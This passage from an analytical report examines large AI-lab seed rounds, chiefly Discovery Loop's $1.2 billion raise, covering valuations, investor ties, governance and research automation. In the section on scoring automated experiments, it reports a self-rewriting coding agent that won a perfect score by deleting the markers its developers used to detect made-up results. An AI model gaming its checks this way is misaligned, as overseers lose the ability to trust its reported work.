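3. A predictor tries to work out the second list from the first.

The training rewards accurate summaries of what comes next, not accurate pixels, so the encoders can learn to drop the leaves and keep the oncoming car. But the encoders could also produce the same list for every video, and the system would then get perfect scores without learning anything about the videos. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the technical work on JEPA goes into preventing it.

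A system that can predict the results of its actions can plan by generating several possible sequences of movements, predicting the outcome of each and picking the one that ends nearest to its goal. LeCun's group at Meta demonstrated this in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which it trained on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The model could then control arms in labs not included in its training data, picking up objects and putting them down elsewhere.

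This was the best evidence available to AMI's investors in March 2026. It showed that the method worked for simple tasks such as picking up a cup, but LeCun's ambitions went far beyond that, and the system belonged to Meta. AMI had no product, and LeBrun warned that commercial uses could be years away.

Five investors co-led the $1.03 billion round: Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Jeff Bezos's investment firm, Bezos Expeditions. That is an unusually large number of leads, and none of them had to vouch for the price alone. FutureSearch lists a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion and no later financing.

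Outsiders have had little to judge AMI by since then. In August its founder, LeCun, became a partner at the investment firm 224 Ventures while remaining AMI's chairman, according to a Bloomberg report cited by FutureSearch. He never ran AMI day to day, so this isn't a departure like those at Thinking Machines, but the person whose name attracted much of the money now has another job.

FutureSearch's median forecast is that AMI will release its first public product, model or API in March 2028, two years after the seed round. FutureSearch sees a 21% chance that a world model will beat the leading language models on a recognized benchmark before 2028. The forecaster acknowledges believing in language models, unlike LeCun, and says this may be one reason AMI came last in a comparison of new labs.

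Language models were still improving in late 2026, and many now take in images and video as well as text. AMI could succeed even if they never reach a limit, because robots and factory controllers need fast, reliable predictions about physical objects, and a language model may be a clumsy way to get them.

### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver led the DeepMind team that built AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He also worked on AlphaStar with Discovery Loop's Oriol Vinyals. Silver specializes in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things, gets a score for the results and adjusts itself to score higher.

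The original AlphaGo began by training on human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules. It started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself over three days. After each game, the program adjusted its network to favor the kinds of moves that had led to wins. It then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. Human examples were unnecessary in this case, and may even have held the earlier program back.

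Ineffable wants to do the same for knowledge in general. Silver describes the goal as a "superlearner" that discovers what it knows from its own experience. Other leading labs also use reinforcement learning, but they apply it to models already trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Silver worries that such models inherit people's ways of thinking along with their knowledge. For instance, a system trained only on texts from before Newton might become very good at repeating the physics of the time without discovering that it was wrong.

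Finding a substitute for a game's score is difficult. In Go, the rules determine who won, and a computer can play millions of games quickly. Outside games, it is often unclear what counts as success, and an attempt may take months. In a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Richard Sutton, another pioneer of the field, proposed using measurements from the world as scores, such as a person's heart rate for a health assistant or exam results for a tutor. But a system trained to maximize one measurement can raise it in ways nobody wanted. For example, a tutor could raise exam results by drilling students on old papers until they hate the subject.

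A program that starts from nothing also needs a lot of computing power to rediscover the arithmetic and grammar that a language model learns from human writing. The plan therefore probably depends on very good simulations, where the program can practice as easily as AlphaGo Zero did.

Ineffable is more similar to Discovery Loop than the other three are. Both companies want AI to run some form of the experimental loop. Discovery Loop is building on existing methods and applies the loop to engineering problems that people have picked, while Ineffable is working on the learning process itself.

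Sequoia and Lightspeed led Ineffable's $1.1 billion round in April 2026, at a valuation of $5.1 billion. Lightspeed later also invested in Discovery Loop. Ineffable was a few months old and had no product or published results of its own, though few founders had more convincing evidence for their central idea than AlphaGo Zero.

Ineffable's seed round is still its only reported financing, according to FutureSearch. The company seems to have no product on sale and no public result showing whether its approach works outside games. FutureSearch's median estimate is that Ineffable will have raised $4.5 billion in total by the end of 2028, with a range from $1.1 billion, which would mean no new money, to $15 billion.

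### Higher prices and working products

A startup can succeed by raising a later round at a higher share price, or by making a working product that people will pay for. Investors hope the higher price is a sign of such a product. So far, none of these four companies has clearly done both.

| Company | Time since seed announcement | Price at the seed | Later price | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
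| Safe Superintelligence | 27 months | $5 billion | $32 billion, in 2025 | None |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Nearly 17 months | $12 billion post-money | About $40 billion pre-money in talks, no closing reported | Tinker and the Inkling models |
| AMI Labs | Nearly 9 months | $3.5 billion pre-money | None reported | None reported |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 7 months | $5.1 billion | None reported | None reported |

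SSI has the higher valuation, though it has no product. Thinking Machines, which does have one, will be valued at $40 billion only if its round closes. That would be between 130 and 400 times its annual revenue, depending on which revenue report is right, so investors would be paying mostly for what they expect the company to become.

A higher valuation is also less of a success than it sounds. SSI's new investors in 2025 bought only about a sixteenth of the company, and the $32 billion valuation assumes that all the other shares were worth the same price. Early investors can't necessarily sell at that price. SSI also shows that the valuation of a famous founder's company can rise several times over without any public evidence that its technology works. If Discovery Loop raises money at a $50 billion valuation next year, that wouldn't by itself show whether it has automated research.

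Working products are better evidence, but they take longer, and how long depends on what the company is making. Thinking Machines was able to launch Tinker three months after announcing its seed round because Tinker initially customized models that other companies had trained. The company's own first model took a year, even though it used a well-understood design.

AMI and Ineffable have had less than a year, and both are attempting something harder than Inkling. Seven or nine months of silence is almost no evidence about whether their ideas are good. But SSI's valuation had risen sixfold by about this age, so investors evidently don't always wait for a product before paying more. AMI and Ineffable may not have tried to raise more money, since a company with a billion dollars in the bank can go a long time without doing so.

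FutureSearch has estimated when each company will first have one of the world's top five models or, for a secretive lab like SSI, when experts will credibly judge it to be at that level. Its central estimates are 2031 for SSI, 2032 for Thinking Machines, 2036 for Ineffable, 2038 for Discovery Loop and 2039 for AMI. The range for Discovery Loop, whose seed round hadn't closed when FutureSearch made the estimate, runs from 2029 to never. These are one forecaster's guesses, and having a top-five model may not matter much to AMI or Discovery Loop. Venture funds typically have to return their investors' money within about ten years, so several of these dates are close to the limit of how long the backers can wait.

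## What investors paid and what they received

Discovery Loop has not said what valuation its investors accepted. The best available figure is about $10 billion, which Business Insider reported in August. At that valuation, $1.2 billion bought 11% or 12% of the company, about half the share that investors in AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence got for slightly less money. Most other terms are also secret. The main exception is an arrangement with Alphabet, which owns shares in the company and supplies its computing power.

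### Two reported prices

According to FutureSearch, Business Insider reported on 13 August that Discovery Loop was discussing raising about $1 billion at a valuation of about $10 billion. On 11 September, Business Insider reported that the company was seeking money at a valuation of about $50 billion, though the terms could still change.

These figures probably describe two separate rounds. Dean had chosen Radical and Khosla to lead the seed round by 5 August, so they had probably agreed on a price by then. The firms would have had little reason to pay five times as much for the same shares a month later. Founders of sought-after companies also often start discussing the next round before finishing the paperwork for the last one. FutureSearch treats the $50 billion as the target for a later raise, and by 25 November it had seen no report that such a raise had closed.

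Some seed investors may still have paid a higher price, though there is no evidence that any did. A company can sell shares at two prices within one round and give the lead investors the lower one. If many of the 200-odd individuals joined in the autumn, they may have paid more than Radical and Khosla.

Thinking Machines Lab wanted a valuation of at least $50 billion for a later round in November 2025, but a year later it was reportedly closing a round at about $45 billion post-money, according to FutureSearch. Ineffable, by contrast, seems to have got the valuation it asked for and slightly more money. *DeepMind Alum Seeks $1B at $4B Valuation for London AI Lab* (2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that David Silver was raising $1 billion in February at a valuation of about $4 billion. By April the company had raised $1.1 billion at $5.1 billion. The first valuation was probably pre-money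 and the second post-money, since $4 billion plus the $1.1 billion raised is $5.1 billion.

Discovery Loop may find it harder to get $50 billion now than in September, because AI shares fell in the autumn. According to FutureSearch, at their lows on 20 November, an index of chip stocks was 42.5% below its record and the Nasdaq-100 was almost 20% below its own.

FutureSearch has also forecast the valuation in Discovery Loop's first "priced" round (one that sets a price per share), if the company announces one by the end of 2027. The median forecast is $28 billion. It blends several possibilities, including a 20% chance that no qualifying round appears, some chance that the seed round was priced near $10 billion, and some chance of a much bigger round next year. It is therefore not an estimate of what the seed investors paid.

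### How much of the company they bought

The stake sold is the money raised divided by the post-money valuation. The calculation is easy for AMI Labs, because Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) specifies that the $3.5 billion valuation did not include the new money:

$1.03 billion ÷ ($3.5 billion + $1.03 billion) = 22.7%

The share that Thinking Machines' investors bought is slightly less certain. After the round closed, outlets such as Particle.news, in *Thinking Machines Lab Raises $2 Billion Seed Round at $12 Billion Valuation*, reported a $12 billion valuation. That figure is probably post-money, because it matches the $10 billion reported earlier plus the $2 billion raised. If so, investors bought about 17% of the company, compared with 14% if it was pre-money.

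The table also shows what 1% of each company cost, which makes rounds of different sizes easier to compare.

| Company | Raised | Post-money valuation | Stake sold | Cost of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | $4.53 billion | 23% | $45 million |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion | 22% | $51 million |
| Safe Superintelligence | $1 billion | $5 billion or $6 billion | 17–20% | $50–60 million |
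| Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion | Probably $12 billion | 17% | $120 million |
| Discovery Loop, if the valuation was $10 billion | $1.2 billion | $10 billion or $11.2 billion | 11–12% | $100–112 million |
| Discovery Loop, if the valuation was $50 billion | $1.2 billion | $50 billion or $51.2 billion | About 2.4% | $500–512 million |

The last two rows are conditional, and the second-to-last is much more likely to describe the seed round. If it does, Discovery Loop's investors paid about twice as much for each percent of the company as investors in AMI and Ineffable had paid a few months earlier, but a little less than Thinking Machines' investors had paid in 2025.

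A high price can mean that investors expected more from Discovery Loop than from the other labs, or that its founders had more bargaining power. Four well-known people were leaving Google together, and investors offered more money than the group wanted to take. A company in that position can sell a small stake and keep the rest for its staff and later rounds.

Some of the same investors had accepted a small stake before. In January, Ricursive Intelligence (2026) announced a $300 million Series A, led by Lightspeed and joined by Radical and others, at a post-money valuation of $4 billion. The round's investors together bought 7.5% of a company that had launched less than two months earlier.

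### What such a price requires

Startup investors expect to lose their money most of the time, so they need their occasional successes to be very large. To see how large at each price, suppose an investor wants three times its money on average, later rounds halve its stake, and it gets nothing back if the company fails.

Suppose this buyer takes the whole $1.2 billion round at a post-money valuation of $10 billion and receives 12% of the company. The company later sells new shares to others, which shrinks the buyer's stake to 6%. (Five rounds that each sold 13% of the company would have this effect.) If Discovery Loop eventually becomes worth $600 billion, the buyer's 6% is worth $36 billion, or 30 times what it paid. A 10% chance of that return is worth three times the money on average, so the buyer has to believe that Discovery Loop has at least a 10% chance of becoming a $600 billion company.

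At a $50 billion valuation, the same $1.2 billion buys only 2.4%, which dilution reduces to 1.2%. If the company reaches $600 billion, that stake is worth $7.2 billion, or six times what the buyer paid. The chance of success now has to be 50%.

In general, under these assumptions:

chance needed = 6 × post-money valuation at entry ÷ value of the company if it succeeds

The 6 assumes that investors want three times their money and lose half their stake. For a $600 billion company, the percentage chance they need equals the entry valuation in billions of dollars. AMI's and Ineffable's investors needed about a 5% chance of that outcome, and Thinking Machines' needed 12%.

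In April 2026 Google agreed to invest in Anthropic at a valuation of $350 billion, according to a Bloomberg report that elffjs shared on a technology forum as *Google plans to invest up to $40B in Anthropic*. Anthropic already had widely used products and large revenues. To be worth $600 billion, Discovery Loop would have to exceed Anthropic's valuation by about 70%. A 10% chance of that is optimistic, but a person who thinks AI will soon do much of the world's research could believe it. A 50% chance is much harder to defend because Discovery Loop has nothing on sale.

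The example leaves out a lot. Tripling the money over 10 years is a return of about 12% a year, and an investor who considered the company very risky might want more. AI labs also need so much computing power that later funding rounds could easily dilute early investors' stakes by more than half. If those rounds diluted the stakes by three-quarters, both required chances would double. At an entry price of $50 billion, Discovery Loop would then have to be certain to reach $600 billion.

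Investors could also recover some money if the company fails. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal to license the technology of the chatbot startup Character.AI and rehire its co-founder Noam Shazeer. A large company might do the same for Dean and his colleagues. But this possibility matters much less than the entry price. Even if investors got all their money back in every failure, the chance of success they need would fall only from 10% to about 7% at the lower price, and from 50% to 40% at the higher one.

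Radical Ventures evidently hopes that Discovery Loop will reach a trillion-dollar valuation. Radical Ventures (2026) announced on 15 September that it had raised the first money for its Breakouts Fund, Canada's largest venture fund ever. The fund will back 12 companies that could reach that valuation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Investor Outlook* (2026). Everything Startups' *Radical Ventures* includes Discovery Loop among them.

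At a $10 billion entry price, the required chance of becoming a trillion-dollar company is 6%. If 12 companies each had that chance and their outcomes were unrelated, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 52%. But their outcomes are closely related, since a long slump in AI would hurt all of them. A fund like this is therefore more likely to end up with no winners than the simple calculation suggests, and also more likely to end up with several.

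Radical announced Discovery Loop in August and more than $1 billion for its new fund six weeks later. Owning a stake in the year's most talked-about startup presumably helps a venture firm raise money, so the deal may have been worth more to Radical than the value of its shares.

Nobody has said which of Radical's funds invested in Discovery Loop. Radical's latest early-stage fund has $650 million, according to BetaKit's *Radical Ventures holds $650-million USD final close for new early-stage AI fund*, and venture funds rarely put much of their money into one company. Some of Radical's contribution may therefore have come from its Breakouts Fund, although Everything Startups calls that a late-stage fund and Discovery Loop was six weeks old. The Breakouts Fund's backers include the Canada Pension Plan's investment board, so some Canadian pensioners may indirectly own a little of Discovery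 Loop.

### Alphabet's shares and computers

Alphabet's part in the deal is unusual because it gives Discovery Loop computing resources as well as money. On launch day Pichai called Google a "founding investor and Cloud partner". Wilson Sonsini describes a long-term partnership for cloud and computing resources. GeekWire reports that Google will supply computing power for at least the first year, and Small (2026) gives the same period in *Four Top Google Scientists Are Leaving to Start Their Own AI Company*, citing Wired.

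The price Discovery Loop pays for that year of computing power is not public. Google may be providing it for free, selling it at a discount, or charging the normal price and guaranteeing only that the chips will be available. A guarantee alone would be valuable to a young lab because AI chips are scarce. Dean wrote in December that the company was running experiments "at a scale on par with much larger organizations", so it evidently has access to plenty of chips.

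It also isn't clear whether any of this computing power counts toward the $1.2 billion. Cloud companies often give startups credits, which work like gift cards for computing time, and an investor can provide credits in exchange for shares. Suppose Alphabet contributed $200 million of the round in credits. Discovery Loop would then have $1 billion in cash and $200 million that it could spend only at Google. The credits would cost Google less than $200 million to provide, because they are valued at the prices it charges customers, so Alphabet would have paid less for its shares than the other investors, who would have paid full price.

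If Alphabet invested cash instead, some of it may return to Google as payment for computing. Nvidia's investments in Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines raise the same issue. Nvidia has also backed AMI, according to Bloomberg, and Ineffable, according to CNBC's *AlphaZero Creator David Silver Raises Record $1.1B Seed for Ineffable Intelligence*, so it has invested in all four of the other companies that raised billion-dollar seeds. Discovery Loop has not named Nvidia as an investor, but it has Alphabet, which designs its own AI chips and competes with Nvidia. Each of the five companies therefore has a shareholder that sells computing power or the chips that provide it.

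Supplier-investors have more reasons to invest than venture firms do. Alphabet may earn money by selling to Discovery Loop even if the shares lose value. It will also work with the company's engineers, since Pichai told staff that the two companies would collaborate on "a research framework for ML systems". It may also have wanted to keep a connection with the people it was losing. Small writes that Pichai tried to persuade the group to stay before agreeing to back them. Alphabet's participation is therefore weak evidence that it expects a high return on its shares.

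Discovery Loop depends on Google for computing power until at least August 2027, and Google has its own large teams working on AI for science. If the two companies' products start to compete, Discovery Loop will be buying its computing power from a rival. Neither company has said what the contract provides for in that case, or whether Google gets any rights to what Discovery Loop invents.

### Who controls the company

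Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can sometimes put the public purpose ahead of profit. Dean told the New York Times that working outside a public company lets the team make decisions that aren't purely in the company's financial interest (Fortune, 2026). The investors have accepted this in principle. For example, the directors could share a medical discovery at a low price, and an investor who wanted the highest price would find it harder to sue them successfully than to sue the directors of an ordinary company.

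The legal form does little to force the company to be generous. Under Delaware law, members of the public who would benefit from its purpose can't sue if the company neglects it. Only shareholders can, and they generally need to own at least 2% of the shares between them. That stake would cost $200 million at a valuation of $10 billion, and $1 billion, or most of this round, at $50 billion. In practice, the founders and a few large investors will decide how seriously to take the public purpose.

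How investors and founders share control depends on votes, which don't always match ownership. Even at the $10 billion price, the seed investors bought too little to outvote the founders if every share has one vote. Sought-after founders sometimes get shares with extra votes, which protect their control when later rounds reduce their stake. Discovery Loop hasn't said whether Dean or the other founders have such shares.

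Thinking Machines is an extreme example of investors giving up control. According to press reports in 2025, Murati's vote on the board outweighs those of all the other directors combined, so the investors who supplied $2 billion can't overrule her there. Her voting power didn't prevent the company's worst crisis so far. When three senior colleagues wanted a change in who ran the technical work, Murati could refuse, but she couldn't stop them from leaving.

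The press also reported a $50 million minimum investment at Thinking Machines, though the company must have made exceptions, since Albania invested only $10 million. Discovery Loop accepted smaller investments. Its $1.2 billion round has more than 200 investors, while a $50 million minimum would have limited it to 24. Hundreds of small investors usually have little say in how a company is run, so the founders gained many allies and gave up little control by admitting them.

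### Terms that remain secret

Discovery Loop hasn't disclosed who sits on its board, though lead investors usually get a seat. It also hasn't disclosed the terms of any liquidation preference, which is investors' right to get their money back before the founders and staff receive anything from a sale of the company. Those terms normally determine how much investors recover if the company does badly.

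Suppose the seed investors own 12%, there have been no later rounds, and another company buys Discovery Loop for $3 billion. Without a preference, the investors receive 12% of the price, or $360 million, and lose 70% of their money. With a standard preference, they take back their $1.2 billion first, and the founders and staff share the remaining $1.8 billion. If the company sells for $100 billion, the preference makes no difference, because the investors would choose 12% of the price instead. A preference can therefore make investors more comfortable with a high valuation. It also means the headline valuation overstates what the founders' shares are worth.

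It is also unknown whether Discovery Loop has received all the money. Large investors sometimes pay in stages. Google committed $10 billion to Anthropic immediately and another $30 billion only if Anthropic met performance targets, according to the report that elffjs shared. Headlines put that investment at "up to" $40 billion. Dean wrote that Discovery Loop had closed the round "to raise $1.2 billion", which suggests that the investors have at least committed the full sum. He didn't mention targets or stages.

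The founders' shares probably come with conditions as well. Investors often require founders to earn their shares over about four years and forfeit any unearned shares if they leave early. This matters more than usual at Discovery Loop because the founders are a large part of what investors bought. Four of Thinking Machines' six founders left within about a year of its seed round. Under these conditions, founders who leave early can lose a lot of money, although a rival that wants them badly enough can compensate them.

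The round may not even have set a share price. Some startups raise money through agreements that convert into shares at the next round, usually with a cap on the conversion price. The $10 billion would then be a cap, and the investors' final stake would depend on the next round. This seems unlikely for a $1.2 billion round with two lead investors, but Discovery Loop hasn't ruled it out.

Some of this should become public, because a Delaware company must file its charter with the state and anyone can order a copy. A venture-backed company's charter normally gives the original price of the investors' shares, their liquidation preference and their voting rights. It also gives the maximum number of shares the company can issue, which together with the price allows a rough estimate of the valuation. Neither Stanciuc nor the Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg cites Discovery Loop's charter.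 The charter wouldn't reveal side agreements or the contract with Google, which are private.

### Who the investors are

The investors in Discovery Loop have many ties to Google, to the founders and to one another. Three of the five venture investors are Kleiner Perkins and the firms of two people who worked there, John Doerr and Vinod Khosla. Kleiner Perkins was one of Google's first large backers in 1999, the year Dean joined. Doerr, whose own investment firm is Doerr Capital, led that investment and joined Google's board. Khosla was a partner at Kleiner Perkins for many years before starting Khosla Ventures in 2004. These investors have had a long time to watch Dean and Ghemawat work, and they or their former colleagues made a fortune from that work.

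Toronto-based Radical had already invested alongside Khosla Ventures four times and Geoffrey Hinton six times, according to Pipeseed's database in 2025. Hinton and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li are also investors in Radical itself, according to BetaKit. Information Age's *Radical Ventures $550m fund for AI start-ups backed by market pioneers* lists both of them, along with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, as backers of an earlier Radical fund.

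Li's ties are the closest. She wrote in an article for Radical that she had joined the firm as a scientific partner and had invested in its fund and some of its companies. Jacobs notes in *Radical Reads* that Radical has also backed Li's own startup, World Labs. According to Fortune (2025), Dean had personally backed 37 AI startups by mid-2025, including World Labs. Li has now invested in Dean's company, as has Radical.

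Dean's December post names seven individuals out of the 200-odd, and six of them have a visible tie to Google, a lead investor or a founder:

- Hinton worked at Google Brain, the team that Dean co-founded, and invests in Radical.
- Li was formerly chief scientist for AI and machine learning at Google's cloud business, and works with Radical. Fortune (2024) describes both connections.
- John Hennessy, a computer scientist and former president of Stanford, joined Google's board in 2004 and became Alphabet's chairman in 2018.
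- Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, joined Google in 2005.
- Raquel Urtasun founded Waabi, a self-driving vehicle company that Radical has funded.
- Yann LeCun is a partner at 224 Ventures, an investment firm that Discovery Loop's Oriol Vinyals has also joined, according to Stanciuc.

Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, is the only one of the seven with no obvious connection of this kind. Dean chose which names to publish, so the seven may not be typical of the whole group. He would naturally mention the most famous people, and many famous computer scientists have worked with Google.

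Discovery Loop's investors also overlap a lot with those in the other large rounds. Lightspeed co-led Ineffable's seed round before it joined Discovery Loop's. Google also invested in Ineffable, and it backed Mirendil with Kleiner Perkins and Doerr Capital. Radical's group of 12 companies includes Periodic Labs, according to Everything Startups. LeCun, who chairs AMI, has invested in Discovery Loop.

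Because of this overlap, the rounds together are weaker evidence of a widely shared view than if five unconnected groups had each studied a different AI lab and decided to invest a billion dollars. Some of the same firms invested in several of the rounds, and they talk to one another. A firm that backs several labs may also think that only one needs to succeed, so Lightspeed doesn't have to decide whether Silver or Dean has the better approach.

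### What a backer's name can vouch for

People who have worked with the founders are in a good position to judge them. Hinton knows what Dean was like as a colleague at Google Brain, and Hennessy could see during his years on the board how much Google relied on Dean's and Ghemawat's systems. These connections make them less independent but better informed than a stranger would be. Many of these investors could also help the company, for example by recommending it to a gifted student.

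Their names are much weaker evidence about the price. Individuals in a round like this don't usually negotiate the price, and they may have invested very little. A wealthy person might put in $100,000 to support an old friend and follow an interesting project. If 200 people each invested that much, they would have supplied $20 million, or less than 2% of the round. Some probably invested far more, but outsiders can learn almost nothing from the length of the list about where the $1.2 billion came from.

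Backing from a well-known investor also doesn't guarantee that the plan will work, even when the investor is an expert. Doudna can judge whether a faster experimental loop would help biologists, but probably not whether Discovery Loop can build one. Hinton has warned for years about the dangers of advanced AI, so his investment may reassure some readers, but it doesn't mean that he has examined the company's safety precautions.

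LeCun's investment is the hardest to interpret. Discovery Loop uses AI agents that write code, and they almost certainly run on the large language models he has long criticized. He may be backing the founders despite their method. He may also think an automated loop would be useful whatever kind of model runs it, since AMI's researchers have to test many ideas too.

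## What research-automation startups offer investors

Research-automation startups promise investors that AI can make experiments much faster and cheaper, and that the discoveries will be worth far more than the computing power needed to make them. The speedup is already partly real in machine learning, where AI agents can run many experiments without help, but the valuable discoveries are mostly a hope. Discovery Loop has nothing for sale, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are automating their own research with much more computing power.

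### How the loop works

Dean was using a simple version of the experimental loop before he left Google. He and Ghemawat taught AI agents to speed up some low-level software by measuring how fast the code ran, changing it and repeating the process. Dean described the method in an interview with Y Combinator, a startup investor, according to 张's *Google首席科学家Jeff Dean*.

Machine-learning experiments take longer, but the steps are similar. Suppose Discovery Loop wants a better learning-rate schedule, which is the rule for how much a model adjusts its parameters after each batch of text. The adjustments usually start large and shrink steadily during training. With invented numbers, one turn of the loop might go like this:

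1. An agent reads the results of earlier experiments and proposes keeping the adjustments large for the first 80% of training, then shrinking them quickly.
2. It edits a few lines of the training code and trains a small model, with 100 million parameters, on 2 billion tokens of text.
3. It tests the model on text that was not in the training data and measures the prediction error. The old recipe scored 3.20 and the new one scores 3.17, which is slightly better.
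4. It trains both versions again from different random starting points. The scores vary by only 0.01 from run to run, so the improvement is probably real.
5. It adds the change to the recipe. The next experiment starts from there and might try 70% or 90% instead of 80%.

Agents do the same things a human researcher would, but they can work without stopping for meetings or sleep. A company can run hundreds of them on different proposals.

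AI probably needs the most help with proposing ideas. Quoc Le has acknowledged that models are not yet very good at coming up with new ideas worth trying (刘, 2026, *只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业*). At first, Discovery Loop's people and its AI will propose ideas together. Jacobs and Rosenberg are describing the goal when they write of an AI that takes every step.

This matters because ideas vary widely in value. Changing a setting from 80% to 70% takes little originality and usually gains little. At Stanford two days after the launch, Dean recalled how Google researchers developed the mixture-of-experts design, which runs only parts of a network at a time. It made training nearly ten times as efficient as the then-standard design, according to 虎嗅网's *Jeff Dean离开Google后首亮相* (2026). A loop that only adjusts settings could run for years without finding a comparable improvement.

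Scoring is harder than it looks. If agents tried 1,000 changes, of which only 10 helped, and each useless change had a 2% chance of looking helpful by luck, the agents would keep the 10 good changes and about 20 useless ones. Two-thirds of their discoveries would be false. Repeating the 30 promising experiments would remove nearly all the false ones with little extra work, but only if the score measures what the company cares about.

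Agents can also game the score, like a tutor who drills students on old exam papers. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 coding agent that rewrites its own software, raised its score on a standard programming test from 20% to 50%. In another experiment, its developers wanted it to stop making up results for tests it hadn't run. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the developers used to detect made-up results.

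The software company Pinggy's *Jeff Dean Left Google After 27 Years to Automate the Scientific Method* (2026) argues that evaluation, rather than running many experiments at once, has always been the hard part. Its main example is The AI Scientist, which the Japanese startup Sakana AI released in 2024. The system turned an idea into a finished paper for about $15. Independent evaluators found that it often mistook well-known ideas for new ones, and its automated reviewer missed serious flaws in its papers. Agents have improved enormously since then, but more capable agents are also better at finding loopholes in a score, so progress in AI doesn't automatically solve the evaluation problem.

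### Why machine learning comes first

Machine learning avoids much of the difficulty of automating research. A computer can calculate a model's prediction error in minutes, while an expert may need several days to judge whether a paper contains a new and important idea. A failed experiment wastes some computing time but harms nobody. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) quotes Richard Socher, who founded the rival company Recursive Superintelligence, making the case: "AI is code, and AI can code."

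Discovery Loop claims on its website that its approach will eventually work for "any learning loop with measurable outcomes" in science and engineering. Many such outcomes take weeks or years to measure. A standard test of how solar panels withstand heat and damp takes 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and buyers expect the panels to last 25 years. Testing a drug in people takes years, and about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail.

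Automation can speed up only the parts of an experiment that the AI controls. Suppose a materials lab takes ten days to test each new alloy. People spend one day planning and analyzing, and furnaces and testing machines take the other nine. An AI that planned and analyzed instantly would cut the cycle to nine days. The lab would have to buy more furnaces to run more experiments at once. It would gain much more if the AI chose better alloys and needed fewer attempts.

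Dean thinks AI will be good at choosing. According to 刘, Dean told the Stanford audience that a model could have nearly doctoral-level knowledge of many scientific fields at once, which no human researcher has. A model might notice that chemists had already solved a problem that was holding up battery engineers.

刘 lists chip design, biology, drug discovery and materials as later fields for the company. Chip design seems the easiest of these to move into from machine learning, because engineers already simulate most of a chip's behavior before manufacture. Biologists have no simulation of the human body nearly as reliable.

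### How the plan could make money

Discovery Loop is its own first customer, so it can test its tools every day without persuading another company to try them. Its gains may also compound. If its automated research makes training cheaper, the company can spend the savings on more experiments, and any better models it produces may propose better experiments.

How much more efficient the company's research can become depends on whether improvements get harder to find. Ten successive gains of 10% would make it 2.6 times as efficient. But if the first gain is 10% and each later one is half the size of the one before, the total never gets much above 21%. Investors in research automation are betting that the gains won't shrink that quickly.

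Discovery Loop earns no revenue by using its own tools, so it will eventually have to sell something. It could sell discoveries, for example by licensing a new battery material to a manufacturer. It could sell software that lets other companies automate their own experiments, much as Thinking Machines sells access to Tinker. Or it could do research for clients, such as a chipmaker that pays it to solve a problem.

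Software and services could bring in money soonest, since many companies have slow code or expensive AI models they want to improve. A major drug or material might earn far more, but only after years of tests. Discovery Loop has not announced which it will choose. *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026), from the hedge fund site HedgeCo, describes the company's commercial plans as undefined.

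Companies also find it hard to keep machine learning discoveries to themselves. Google researchers published the mixture-of-experts design in 2017. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who interviewed Dean at Stanford, said that nearly all leading models now use it or show its influence. Many of those models belong to Google's competitors. Discovery Loop could keep its best results secret, but 虎嗅网 says the public benefit corporation's aims include sharing them. The more it shares, the more it will have to rely on selling software or services.

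### Where $28 million per employee goes

Dividing the round by the staff in December gives:

$1.2 billion ÷ 43 employees = $27.9 million per employee

Salaries explain only a small part of the $1.2 billion round. If each employee cost $2 million a year, which is generous even for AI researchers, the money would last 14 years. The company will hire more people, but most of the money is probably for computing. Jacobs and Rosenberg write that automating the scientific method will take state-of-the-art models and "the largest of distributed computing infrastructure".

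A rule of thumb shows why the costs grow so quickly:

operations needed for training ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each training token, a model does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to calculate how its parameters should change. The small model in the example above has 100 million parameters and trains on 2 billion tokens, so it needs about 1.2 billion billion operations. A chip that does 400 trillion useful operations a second would finish in 50 minutes. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, the experiment costs $2.50.

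The table uses the same assumptions for larger models.

| Parameters | Tokens | Cost of one run | Cost of 5,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | $2.50 | $12,500 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | $250 | $1.25 million |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | $25,000 | $125 million |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | $2.5 million | $12.5 billion |

Training a model ten times as large on ten times as much text costs 100 times as much. Small experiments are very cheap, but a change that helps a small model may not help a large one, so Discovery Loop has to retest its best ideas at larger sizes. Its entire seed round would pay for 480 runs at the largest size in the table.

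These figures leave out the cost of running the agents. An agent that reads thousands of lines of code and reasons for an hour before making a change could easily use more than $2.50 of computing power, so planning a small experiment may cost more than running it.

Research-automation startups can begin with much less than a billion dollars. Hiverge, co-founded by the former DeepMind researcher Alhussein Fawzi, uses AI to design new algorithms. It raised a $5 million seed round in September 2025, and Dean was one of its investors, according to Fortune (2025). Discovery Loop raised far more because it wants to build its own AI models and infrastructure and eventually work in many fields.

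Discovery Loop's capital per employee is high, but Safe Superintelligence had about $100 million per employee when it announced its first billion. The ratio partly reflects Discovery Loop's plans, since the founders want "a handful of people" to do research that now takes massive teams. If they succeed, high capital per employee will be normal for such companies. But the ratio doesn't measure progress, because it would be just as high if they failed.

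### Discovery Loop's evidence so far

In the December post, Dean gave two numbers about the technology and mentioned some early users. All three claims come from the company, which hasn't published the data behind them.

#### More than 5,000 improvement loops

The 5,000 loops averaged about 42 a day between the launch and 2 December, or roughly one a day for each current employee. The agents worked on the company's models, its infrastructure and "subproblems for future directions".

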